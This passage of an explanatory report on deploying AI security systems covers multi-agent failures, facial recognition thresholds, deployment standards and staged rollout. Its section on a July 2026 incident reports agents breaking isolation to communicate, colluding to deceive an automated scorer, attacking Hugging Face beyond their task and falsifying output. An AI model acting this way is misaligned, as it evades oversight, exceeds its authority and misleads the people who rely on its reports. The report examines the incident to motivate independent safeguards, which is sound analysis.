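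$$\beta k > \delta$$

If $\beta$ is 10%, $\delta$ is 20% and each agent reads three others, the error spreads, because 3 × 10% is more than 20%. If each agent reads only one other, the error dies out. For less regular networks, the paper replaces $k$ with a number called the spectral radius, which measures how strongly the connections can amplify a signal.

In the paper's main model, every estimate of $\delta$ was 2.5% or less, so agents hardly ever dropped an error once they had adopted it. The condition also does not detect the risk in one-way chains, where no agent's output returns to that agent. Such a chain has a spectral radius of zero, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last. A triage system in which several agents investigate and a final one writes the verdict is close to this design.

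Checking results before combining them seems to help. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several ways of organising groups, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget. By the paper's measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, and 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent checked them. A coordinator that tends to miss the same errors as the other agents would presumably help less.

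### Adaptation between agents

Agents can also change their behaviour in response to one another, so an agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a group. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that each held one of two opinions, such as preferring renewable energy or fossil fuels. At each step, they picked an agent at random, told it what all the others thought and asked for its opinion. They tested nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions.

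A simple formula fitted almost all the results. Let $m$ be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. The chance that an agent chooses the first is

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ now measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ how much they favour the first opinion anyway. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

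Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. When 90% of the group hold the second opinion, it chooses the first only 6% of the time. A large group that starts with this majority will tend to keep it, although every agent leans toward the first opinion. Testing one agent alone would reveal its preference but not how strongly a majority influences it.

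With one model, more than 60% of the opinion pairs were in the range where a group can get stuck like this. On one topic, adding 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50 changed the group's opinion, and it did not change back after those agents were removed. On another topic, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

These agents had no evidence to examine and no memory of earlier rounds, so it is unclear how far the results apply to agents that investigate alerts. An agent that can read the logs has a reason to disagree with the majority. Still, having each agent record its verdict before it sees the others' would be an easy precaution.

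The number of agents can also affect how a group behaves. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that met in pairs and scored points when both chose the same word from a list of two. In one case, the agents individually preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Outcomes became more predictable as groups grew, and above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always agreed on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with five agents may therefore be misleading about how fifty will behave.

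### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

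Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They set up joint projects to deceive the automated scorer. The attack grew out of these projects and seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work. Some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

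It isn't clear how much of the July incident emerged from the agents' interaction. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that people can mistake any failure involving several agents for one caused by their interaction. Many of the agents in the incident had started looking for ways to cheat before they found each other, and agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. A careful test of single agents might have revealed that willingness, but it couldn't have revealed how the agents would divide the work or what hundreds of them could do that way.

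The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they studied and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' activity, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe these AI readers as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the communication. The broad outline seems solid, but the account of why agents acted as they did is less certain.

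### When the whole is predictable

People rely every day on complicated systems whose interactions they can't fully predict. Anyone can plug in a tested kettle without studying the power station, because the socket supplies a standard voltage and a fuse limits the current. One can reply to Perrow that many composed systems are predictable if engineers restrict how their parts can affect each other.

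Some of the evidence on AI agents supports this reply. De Marzo and colleagues predicted fairly accurately how many stubborn agents it would take to change a group's opinion, using only measurements of how individual agents respond to a majority. But their agents could only choose between two opinions. On more realistic tasks, Kim, Gu and colleagues correctly predicted the best way to organise the agents in 87% of new cases. Their model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it was better at choosing a design than at predicting how well it would work.

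Anyone who asks where the load goes can also predict the server cascade with one line of arithmetic. I think the reply is right about systems whose restrictions hold. But the agents in the July incident were supposed to be in separate compartments, about as restricted as an interface can be, and the separation failed. So the hospital group should test whether its agents, servers and tools can affect each other in ways its diagrams don't show.

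### Testing the whole

The group can start by simulating the whole system. A simulation of the appointment system would immediately show the cascade if it included the transfer of an isolated server's load to the others. Large groups of agents take a lot of compute to run, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in every possible situation, then simulated populations from those records. The results closely matched those of real model runs. This was feasible because the agents chose between only two words. It is much harder to record the choices of an agent that writes reports and uses tools.

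A simulation also includes only the connections its builders know about. If it had treated the 1,200 July agents as isolated, it would have shown them working alone. Simulated analysts may also be calmer and more careful than real ones working at three in the morning.

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see what happens. The group could isolate one server in a copy of the appointment system, or give one triage agent a false claim and count how many others repeat it. Xie and colleagues did the latter, planting one false statement and tracing which agents relied on it. If the appointment system has ten servers, injecting a single false alarm reveals the cascade. With twenty servers, every test of one failure passes, and only a test of two failures together reveals the problem. Testing every combination is rarely practical, because a system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible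 pairs of failures and more than 160,000 sets of three. Fault injection is also limited to the faults that testers think of.

The group should also repeat its tests with different numbers of agents and servers, including more than it plans to use. This would show whether the results depend on size, but it could miss a change between two of the tested sizes or above the largest one. If the group later doubles the number of agents, it needs to test again.

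### Rate limits and independent stops

Because tests will miss some interactions, the group also needs safeguards that limit the damage. One is a rate limit, such as letting the system isolate only one server every ten minutes. After the first false alarm, the remaining nine servers carry 88.9 units each and the rule would isolate them all, but the limit gives staff ten minutes to notice. If nobody does, the system still isolates the rest, one every ten minutes.

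The same limit would be dangerous during a real attack. If malware infected 50 laptops, isolating one every ten minutes would take more than eight hours. The group should set a looser limit for laptops than for servers. It should also set each limit in advance as a fixed number. The program that sold futures in the flash crash was limited to 9% of trading volume, but the crash raised the volume, so the limit rose too.

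An independent stop is a fixed rule, run by ordinary software or a physical switch, that halts the system regardless of the AI's output. At the bottom of the flash crash, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and prices began to recover. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening. Coordination matters because firms that paused separately made the crash in individual shares worse. Stops also have to trigger in time. The American market had circuit breakers that could have halted all share trading, but the crash didn't trigger any of them.

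For the appointment system, ordinary software could block any isolation that would push the remaining servers above 88 units. With ten servers, it would block even the first isolation, so a server that an attacker really controlled would stay connected until an analyst intervened. Adding an eleventh server would help more, because the 800 units would then come to about 73 per server, and losing one would leave the other ten with 80 each.

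An independent stop is useful only if the AI can't interfere with it or with the measurements it depends on. METR found that about 7% of the agent records it examined contained output the agents had falsified, though only in small tests. A stop that relied on such records might have failed. The group should therefore run the stop on separate machines its agents can't access, and measure each server's load directly instead of relying on an agent's report.

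## Deciding whether the evidence justifies deployment

The hospital group now has figures for its detector, its analysts and some of the ways its systems can fail together. It could use at least four standards to decide whether those figures justify deploying the detector, and a detector can pass some of them and fail others.

### Four standards

The group could require only that the new process do better than the present one. The argument for this standard is that the alternative to an imperfect system is usually an imperfect person. In the shadow run, the analysts missed 50 of 300 attacks and the detector missed 30, so waiting for a detector that misses nothing would keep the worse process in place. But if the present process is bad, a new one can do better and still be bad. British police use software to search for faces among custody photographs. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police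 forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that, in government tests, a 2021 update returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but also produced more false matches for women than for men. Defenders of the standard can reply that an organisation should compare the two processes for each group of people and each kind of attack, not just on totals. That would reveal the ten attacks that only the analysts caught, but a system only slightly better than a bad predecessor for every group and kind of attack would still pass.

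Comparing expected losses takes account of what each error costs. Suppose the detector replaces the analysts' own search and isolates every laptop it flags. Its errors cost about €100,000 a day, half from missed attacks and half from isolating clean laptops. The analysts miss one attack in six, which costs about €83,000 a day. (This figure leaves out wages and assumes that the analysts never isolate a clean laptop.) The detector catches more attacks but costs the group about €17,000 a day more, so it passes the first standard and fails this one.

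Many people distrust such sums because they let one person's gain cancel another's loss. A face search may help thousands of victims of crime and lead to the arrest of a few dozen innocent people, and the total is the same whether those arrested are a cross-section of the public or nearly all young Black women. An organisation can calculate the loss separately for each group and decide against deployment if one does much worse than the rest. This is sensible, but it adds a fairness rule that doesn't follow from minimising the total.

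A fixed limit on the worst error is harder to manipulate than a cost estimate. A manager who wants the system can lower the estimated cost of a server outage until the total favours deployment, but she can't do that to a rule that allows one wrongful outage a year. However, a system can meet a limit on one error by making more of the other. For example, a detector that never isolates the records server causes no wrongful outages, but it also fails to stop attacks on that server. Limiting both errors may rule out every available system, including the process the group uses today. Checking whether a system meets a limit on rare errors also takes more test cases than most organisations will ever have.

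Some people would refuse any system that can't give an intelligible reason for its output, however well it scores. Someone facing arrest can dispute a reason but not a similarity score, and an official who sees the reason may notice that it depends on an old address. But a fluent reason can make a wrong answer more convincing, and witnesses can seldom explain how they recognised a face. A more defensible requirement is a reason to act rather than a reason for the output, meaning facts that someone can check without the software, such as a log record or a phone call to the laptop's owner. An accurate but opaque system could then still help people decide where to look.

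### What British intelligence officials would accept

Senior British officials asked for something close to this in an exercise in January 2024. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how intelligence analysts should present AI-derived findings to people making national security decisions. Two government intelligence bodies commissioned the research from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers first spoke to 30 analysts and officials in interviews and focus groups. In the exercise, they then gave 16 senior officials a fictional threat to an election, with invented output from a classification system, and watched how the officials used the output.

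The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they normally examine other intelligence. They trusted it more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They were willing to use its output to start an investigation or direct the search for more information, but not to take high-stakes action on that output alone. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret.

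Participants' technical knowledge varied a lot, and those with more of it led the discussion. One who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Hughes and colleagues recommend keeping the main assessment readable for everyone, offering technical detail on request, and having experts brief officials shortly before major decisions. They also recommend a formal accreditation scheme, because the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems at the time.

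The exercise shows what officials were prepared to accept, not whether they were right. The output was fictitious, so nobody could check whether their caution led to better decisions. They knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The study also excluded operational and tactical decisions, which are most of the decisions a security team makes. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar. They may be right, but familiarity with chatbots is not evidence that a threat classifier works.

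Corroboration also has to be independent. If an AI system picks out a suspect and then chooses the documents an analyst reads about him, the documents may well seem to confirm its choice. The official rule for police face searches is much the same as the one these officials favoured, and later experience with those searches shows that people can fail to provide an independent check even when the rule requires one.

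### The cost of not deploying

Refusing to use a system also has drawbacks. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI can find things in intelligence data that other methods can't, leaving it unused breaks the profession's principle that assessments should be comprehensive. One participant warned that not using AI could lead to "intelligence failure".

The hospital group can estimate what waiting costs. Suppose the analysts keep doing their own search while the detector isolates the laptops it flags. Together they miss 20 of 300 attacks, which costs about €33,000 a day. Isolating clean laptops by mistake adds €50,000, bringing the total to about €83,000, the same as today. If the IT department learns to reconnect a clean laptop within minutes, so that a wrong isolation costs €100 instead of €500, the total falls to about €43,000. Each day without the detector then costs the group about €40,000.

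If the group extends its test of the detector from 299 attacks to 2,995, it will need another 270 days and, at €40,000 a day, forgo nearly €11 million. The extra tests are worth it only if they could uncover a fault likely to cost more than that. A vendor will naturally quote the €40,000 figure, but it comes from the same results whose reliability is in question. If the detector is worse than it looked, waiting costs less and may save money.

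### Conditions that change the answer

The €100 laptop example shows why it matters whether someone can undo a mistake. If staff can reverse an isolation quickly, the group can also discover a bad detector before it does much harm, so it can start with weaker evidence than it would need for an irreversible action.

A second condition is how long people have to intervene. If an analyst has an hour, her check is part of the process, so the group can test her and the detector together. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute and no good second source of information. When a check is that weak, the software has to meet the standard more or less by itself.

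A tiny error rate can still affect many people when a system scans enough faces. Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* describes official guidance that false alerts should generally be 0.1% or lower, one of the few numerical standards in this field. Police in Hampshire scanned 406,001 faces in a year and made 26 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. At a 0.1% false alert rate, the cameras would have wrongly picked out about 400 people, or some 15 for every arrest. This is what the limit would allow, not what happened in Hampshire. A shop that scans 500 people a day would raise a false alert about every other day at the same rate.

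Who suffers from an error also matters. The hospital group is harmed by both missed attacks and wrong isolations, so it has a reason to balance them sensibly, though its patients share the risk. A police force that searches custody photographs benefits from a correct match, but a false match harms a stranger whose photograph resembles the suspect and who had no say in the threshold. When errors harm outsiders, there is a good case for having someone other than the user set the threshold, or at least check it.

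### Live facial recognition in Britain

Facial recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, which is not a probability, and reports a possible match when the score is above the match threshold.

In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the NEC software used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in summer 2022, and the laboratory later ran the video against two sets of photographs. One set included the volunteers, to measure how often the software recognised them. The other contained about 178,000 photographs of other people, so any match with a volunteer was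 false.

With detection settings held constant, the software recognised volunteers on 85% of their walks at a threshold of 0.60. Mansfield estimated that with a watchlist of 10,000 people, about 14 in every 100,000 passers-by would set off a false alert. At 0.64, recognition fell to 79% and false alerts to fewer than 4 in 100,000. At 0.56, recognition rose to 94%, but false alerts rose to 65 in 100,000 and were no longer spread evenly across racial groups. Of the 33 volunteers whom the software wrongly matched at that setting, 22 were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks.

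Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where operations allow. The test recorded no false matches at 0.64, but this is weaker evidence than the 4,000 walks suggest, because only about 400 people took part and one person's walks aren't independent of each other.

The Metropolitan Police have used a facial recognition threshold of 0.64 since July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. South Wales Police use the same figure and require a full written rationale for lowering it. Essex Police set a threshold of 55, which can't be compared directly with 0.64 because it belongs to another company's software with a different scale. No British law sets a threshold. According to the article, NPL recommends 0.64, which is stricter than Mansfield's actual advice.

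### The dispute over police photograph searches

Police also use facial recognition after a crime, to compare a picture from a security camera or phone with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. This search uses software from a different company, Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested it with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. In the table, a correct match means the software found a volunteer who was in the database, and a false match means it returned somebody when the volunteer was not in it.

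| Threshold | Correct matches | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match, but it made the software miss some groups more often than others. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. If the only requirement were a limit on false matches, the 0.90 setting would pass, and nobody would notice that the software is worse at finding Black people whom the police have good reason to look for, including missing people.

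The police would need to repeat the test with real images before they could rely on 0.85 or any other threshold. The results so far favor 0.85, which removes more than nine in ten false matches and loses 1.6 percentage points of correct ones. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many pictures from security cameras. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, so it is far more likely to contain a lookalike.

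Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold but reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to its documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, objected that convenience is a weak reason for overriding fundamental rights.

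At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead. The argument in the reported documents is based on the number of leads, which can't settle the dispute because it doesn't show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. In the laboratory's test, going from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If real searches behaved similarly, most of the lost leads were probably wrong, but many could have been right if real pictures are much worse than the volunteers'. The police could find out by tracing what became of a random sample of the leads that only the lower threshold produces.

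The government has not disclosed the current threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the setting police use, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where 3% to 33% of searches for someone not in the database returned a false match. The summary gives no false match rate for the setting police use and says only that some groups are more likely to appear wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

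The Home Office's main defence is that a match is intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator has to compare the faces, an investigating officer has to review the result, and they have to find corroboration before acting. The laboratory did not test whether these checks correct the software's errors. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a search wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes, and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said that its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, but it has acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed. Comparing two faces that software has already picked out as similar does not provide independent corroboration, because it relies on the same resemblance. Checking an alibi or a phone's location would be better.

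Oversight was also weak. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing not to have been told about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

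The UK government now plans a law and a regulator that could pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Police would have to show evidence from independent tests that their software isn't biased by age, sex or race. The government says the replacement for the Cognitec software did well in independent tests. It should reach police in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs heard of the problem.

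Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that twelve rights groups want a judge or other independent authority to approve each deployment of live facial recognition. They would allow it only for purposes such as finding serious offenders or missing people. Better accuracy would not fully satisfy them, because they object partly to scanning crowds at all. In April 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy, finding that the policy placed sufficient legal constraints on the technology's use. Whether a use is lawful, whether it is accurate enough and whether it is worth having are separate questions.

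### Evolv's weapons scanners

American schools bought Evolv's weapons scanners partly because of the company's claims about them. People walk through the scanners without emptying their pockets, and software decides whether an item could be a weapon. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of falsely claiming that the scanners could detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. According to its complaint, a seven-inch knife passed through a scanner in October 2022, and a student then used it to stab another student. The FTC also said that raising the sensitivity to catch more knives had led to a false alarm rate of 50%.

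At that rate, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to search about 500 harmless bags every morning. At 30 seconds each, the searches would take more than four hours of staff time. A school might accept that, since a bag search does little lasting harm. But if one setting lets a large knife through and the other stops half the pupils, changing the sensitivity won't make the scanner good enough, and the school needs a different scanner or another way of finding knives.

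Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement barred it from making unsupported claims about its scanners' performance and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The settlement did not set a minimum detection rate, so buyers still have to decide what performance they need and test for it.

### The reported 90% check on Lavender

The best-known example of a single percentage used to justify deployment comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked, and found that it was right about their affiliation in 90% of cases.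 According to the report, the military then approved the system for wide use, and it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and that its information systems are merely tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target meets the legal conditions. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Outsiders cannot inspect the system or the test, so they cannot verify the 90% figure, which comes from anonymous sources.

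If the officers' account is right, the sample size was not the main problem. With 300 people checked and 270 correct, the true rate would plausibly be between 86% and 93%. If the 90% rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly marked. The sources also said that the number of people marked depended on where commanders set the cut-off. The system would normally be right less often about the people added by a lower cut-off, so a check at one cut-off doesn't support using another.

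The check also measured the wrong thing. The checkers judged whether a person belonged to an armed group, which doesn't establish that he is a lawful target, that he is in the building about to be bombed, or how many other people are there. A precision of 90% would be far more than enough for isolating the hospital group's laptops, which makes sense even at a 1% chance of an attack. For a strike that kills the person and perhaps his family, one wrong identification in ten is very hard to defend, and a 20-second review would not reduce that error rate much.

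Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, describe Lavender as an AI tool that identified targets with minimal human oversight, which the military denies. They focus on decisions to go to war, and point out that it may be impossible to test a system realistically for this use until leaders have made the decision and experienced its consequences. Wargames can help, but they depend on their designers' assumptions about the enemy. If an action is irreversible and nobody can test the system realistically, even its supporters have little evidence to offer, and it seems wiser to limit the system to suggesting what people should investigate.

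### What current rules require

The main rules in Europe and America require testing and human oversight, but none sets a minimum accuracy for deploying a security system.

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing and border control. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy for their purpose, and providers must state that level in the instructions. When a system identifies people remotely by their face or other biometrics, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few serious purposes and with prior authorisation. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes,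 so it may not cover a counter-terrorism service even when it covers a police force using the same software.

The high-risk duties have also been delayed, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The hospital group's detector probably wouldn't be high-risk anyway, because under the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

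US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons but not autonomous cyber tools. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapons work as expected in realistic tests against enemies who adapt. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use, but some supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or mass attacks are exempt.

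The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets requirements for American civilian agencies that use AI as a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test the system beforehand under realistic conditions, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. If the system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it or obtain a waiver. The memorandum excludes national security systems.

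Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive, JSP 936, in November 2024, after the Turing Institute study. It requires teams to assess an AI system's risks, gather evidence that the system is dependable and name the people responsible for it, and riskier uses need more senior approval. The directive provides some of the assurance that the officials in the exercise wanted, but it applies only within defence.

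Regulators have good reasons not to set a single figure for every system. It would be too strict for laptops and too lax for missiles, and an organisation could meet it by choosing easy test cases. But words like "appropriate" let the organisation that wants the system decide what counts as enough. That is how British police came to lower a threshold they had raised a month earlier. Regulators could instead require each user to publish its own limits for both kinds of error before testing, and to publish the test conditions and the results for each affected group.

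The hospital group can do this without waiting for a regulator. For laptops, it could let the detector act alongside the analysts once tests show that this would lower expected loss and staff can reconnect a clean laptop within minutes. For the records server, where one mistake affects every ward at once, the current evidence justifies only calling an analyst when the detector flags something.

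## Introducing the system in stages and checking it in use

After shadow running, the hospital group can give the system authority over one kind of action at a time. This limits the risk while the group learns how its analysts behave once they rely on the system.

### Four stages of authority

| Stage | What the system may do | Evidence for moving up | Event that forces a return |
|---|---|---|---|
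| Advice only | Flag alerts and draft verdicts | Analysts catch more attacks with the advice than without it | They catch fewer with it |
| Action with approval | Prepare an isolation for an analyst to approve | Isolating without approval would cost less, and staff can reconnect clean laptops quickly | Analysts approve too many wrong proposals in tests |
| Reversible action | Isolate laptops, then tell the analysts | Staff keep reversing mistakes in time, and tests of the whole system find no cascades | Staff fail to reverse a mistake in time, or isolations exceed a daily limit |
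| Wider authority | Do the same for one more type of machine | The same evidence, collected again for each type | The system acts outside its authority, or its logs or stop fail |

In the first stage, the group could run 200 test attacks and hide the AI's advice for 100 of them, chosen at random. In the shadow run, the analysts caught 83% of attacks, and the analysts and detector together caught 93%. If the analysts now catch 83 of 100 without advice and 93 of 100 with it, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

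In the second stage, the group can find out whether analyst approval is worth its cost. With the error rates assumed earlier, consulting an analyst about a laptop is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is at most 8.6%. If quick reconnection cuts the cost of a wrong isolation from €500 to €100, that limit drops to 1.5%, and the system should isolate most flagged laptops without asking. The group therefore has to time its reconnections before it moves to the next stage. If staff reconnect 299 laptops in a row within 15 minutes each, that supports the claim that they can do so at least 99% of the time.

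Some actions cannot reach the third stage as they stand. For example, stopping a suspicious program wipes its memory, which may hold the only evidence of what an attacker did. Other actions need only a small change, such as having an agent quarantine suspected phishing emails instead of deleting them, so that staff can restore any that are legitimate.

The records server stays at the first stage, whatever the system achieves on laptops.

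Some events should end a stage at once, such as an isolation the system wasn't authorized to make. Others, such as missed attacks, happen partly by chance, so the group has to choose carefully how many attacks to stage and how many misses to allow. If the group stages ten attacks a month and withdraws authority when the detector misses two or more, a healthy detector with 90% recall would fail in 26% of months, and managers would soon start ignoring the rule. If it stages 40 attacks and withdraws authority at eight or more misses, the healthy detector fails in about 4% of months, while one whose recall has dropped to 70% fails in about 94%.

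The return should be automatic, because people who benefit from a system find reasons to keep it, as British police forces did with their lower face-matching threshold. Authority should also expire on a fixed date, and it should lapse when the vendor changes the model, because the evidence came from the old version.

### What a staged release would have limited in July 2024

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a routine update to the software that watches its customers' Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. According to The Hacker News (2024), the failure centred on a new type of detection rule that expected 21 inputs when the software supplied 20, and CrowdStrike's validation check had let the update through. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors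 that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems were caught in reboot loops.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had kept crashing before they could download a correction, so people had to repair them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), it took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

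CrowdStrike has since adopted staged deployment. The Stack's *CrowdStrike RCA leaves a lacuna, firm rebuts vulnerability claims* quotes its plan to test updates on a few machines first (canary testing), then release them to larger and larger groups or roll them back. If the July update had gone to 1,000 machines first, the fault would still have crashed those machines, but the crashes would have been obvious within minutes and the other 8 million machines would have been spared.

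Staging works this well only for faults that are common and visible. If a fault crashes one machine in 1,000, a first group of 100 has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Faults without visible symptoms are harder to detect. Suppose an update cuts the hospital detector's recall from 90% to 70%, and a tenth of the hospitals receive it first. Together they face about one attack a day, so the update causes one extra missed attack every five days, and nobody records it. The hospital group would have to simulate attacks at those sites to notice the drop.

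Staging also has to cover everything that changes a system's behaviour. CrowdStrike's customers could already delay new versions of the sensor software, but the July update was a different kind of file that bypassed this control. For the hospital group, the equivalent changes are a new model, a reworded prompt or a changed threshold. However, the hospitals updated last wait longer for protection against new attacks.

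### What analysts have done with AI in live work

The best record of how analysts use AI comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly asked it to explain things. In 31% of queries, they asked for help understanding or writing a computer command, often in a question as short as "what does this do". Another 22% were about writing, such as rewording an incident report, and 11% were about code.

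Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, the share was 3%, and seven analysts sent them. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves.

That reading is reasonable, but the set-up may partly explain the 4% figure. The model had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and company rules prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data. It often lacked the information to determine whether a command was malicious on a particular customer's network, so analysts had little reason to ask. The figure may also understate the model's influence. When analysts asked only what a command did, the answers often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps, which is close to giving a verdict.

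The logs also don't show whether the answers were right or whether analysts followed them, so they can't be used to measure appropriate reliance. Use varied widely among the 45 analysts, all of whom had volunteered. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 were light users. One analyst stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and two others kept using the tool for months after apparent errors.

Newer agents, such as Elastic's, write a verdict before an analyst asks for one, so the share of analysts who request verdicts no longer measures how much analysts rely on them.

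*Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, presented in February 2026) describes how two graduate students spent six months in a company's fully remote security team. They handled alerts for a month before taking on other duties, then built tools with the analysts. One tool investigated the causes of incidents, one wrote database queries, and one looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security software and drafted emails to their owners. A person reviewed each email before it was sent.

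Introducing the tools in stages exposed practical problems that a laboratory test would miss. At first, analysts didn't understand how to use the tools or what data the tools could access. They were willing to help write the reference documents for the query tool, but kept putting it off until their director required it.

This study gives weaker evidence about behaviour than the eSentire logs. The researchers observed people at work, but they judged the tools, which they had built themselves, mainly by what analysts told them. A month after the researchers left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. Hahn and colleagues take one analyst's remark that the team used them "when we need to use it" as a sign that the tools helped without making the team dependent on them. The remark could equally describe people who trust the tools too much when they use them, since nobody measured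 whether the tools' answers were right.

### What practitioners say about it

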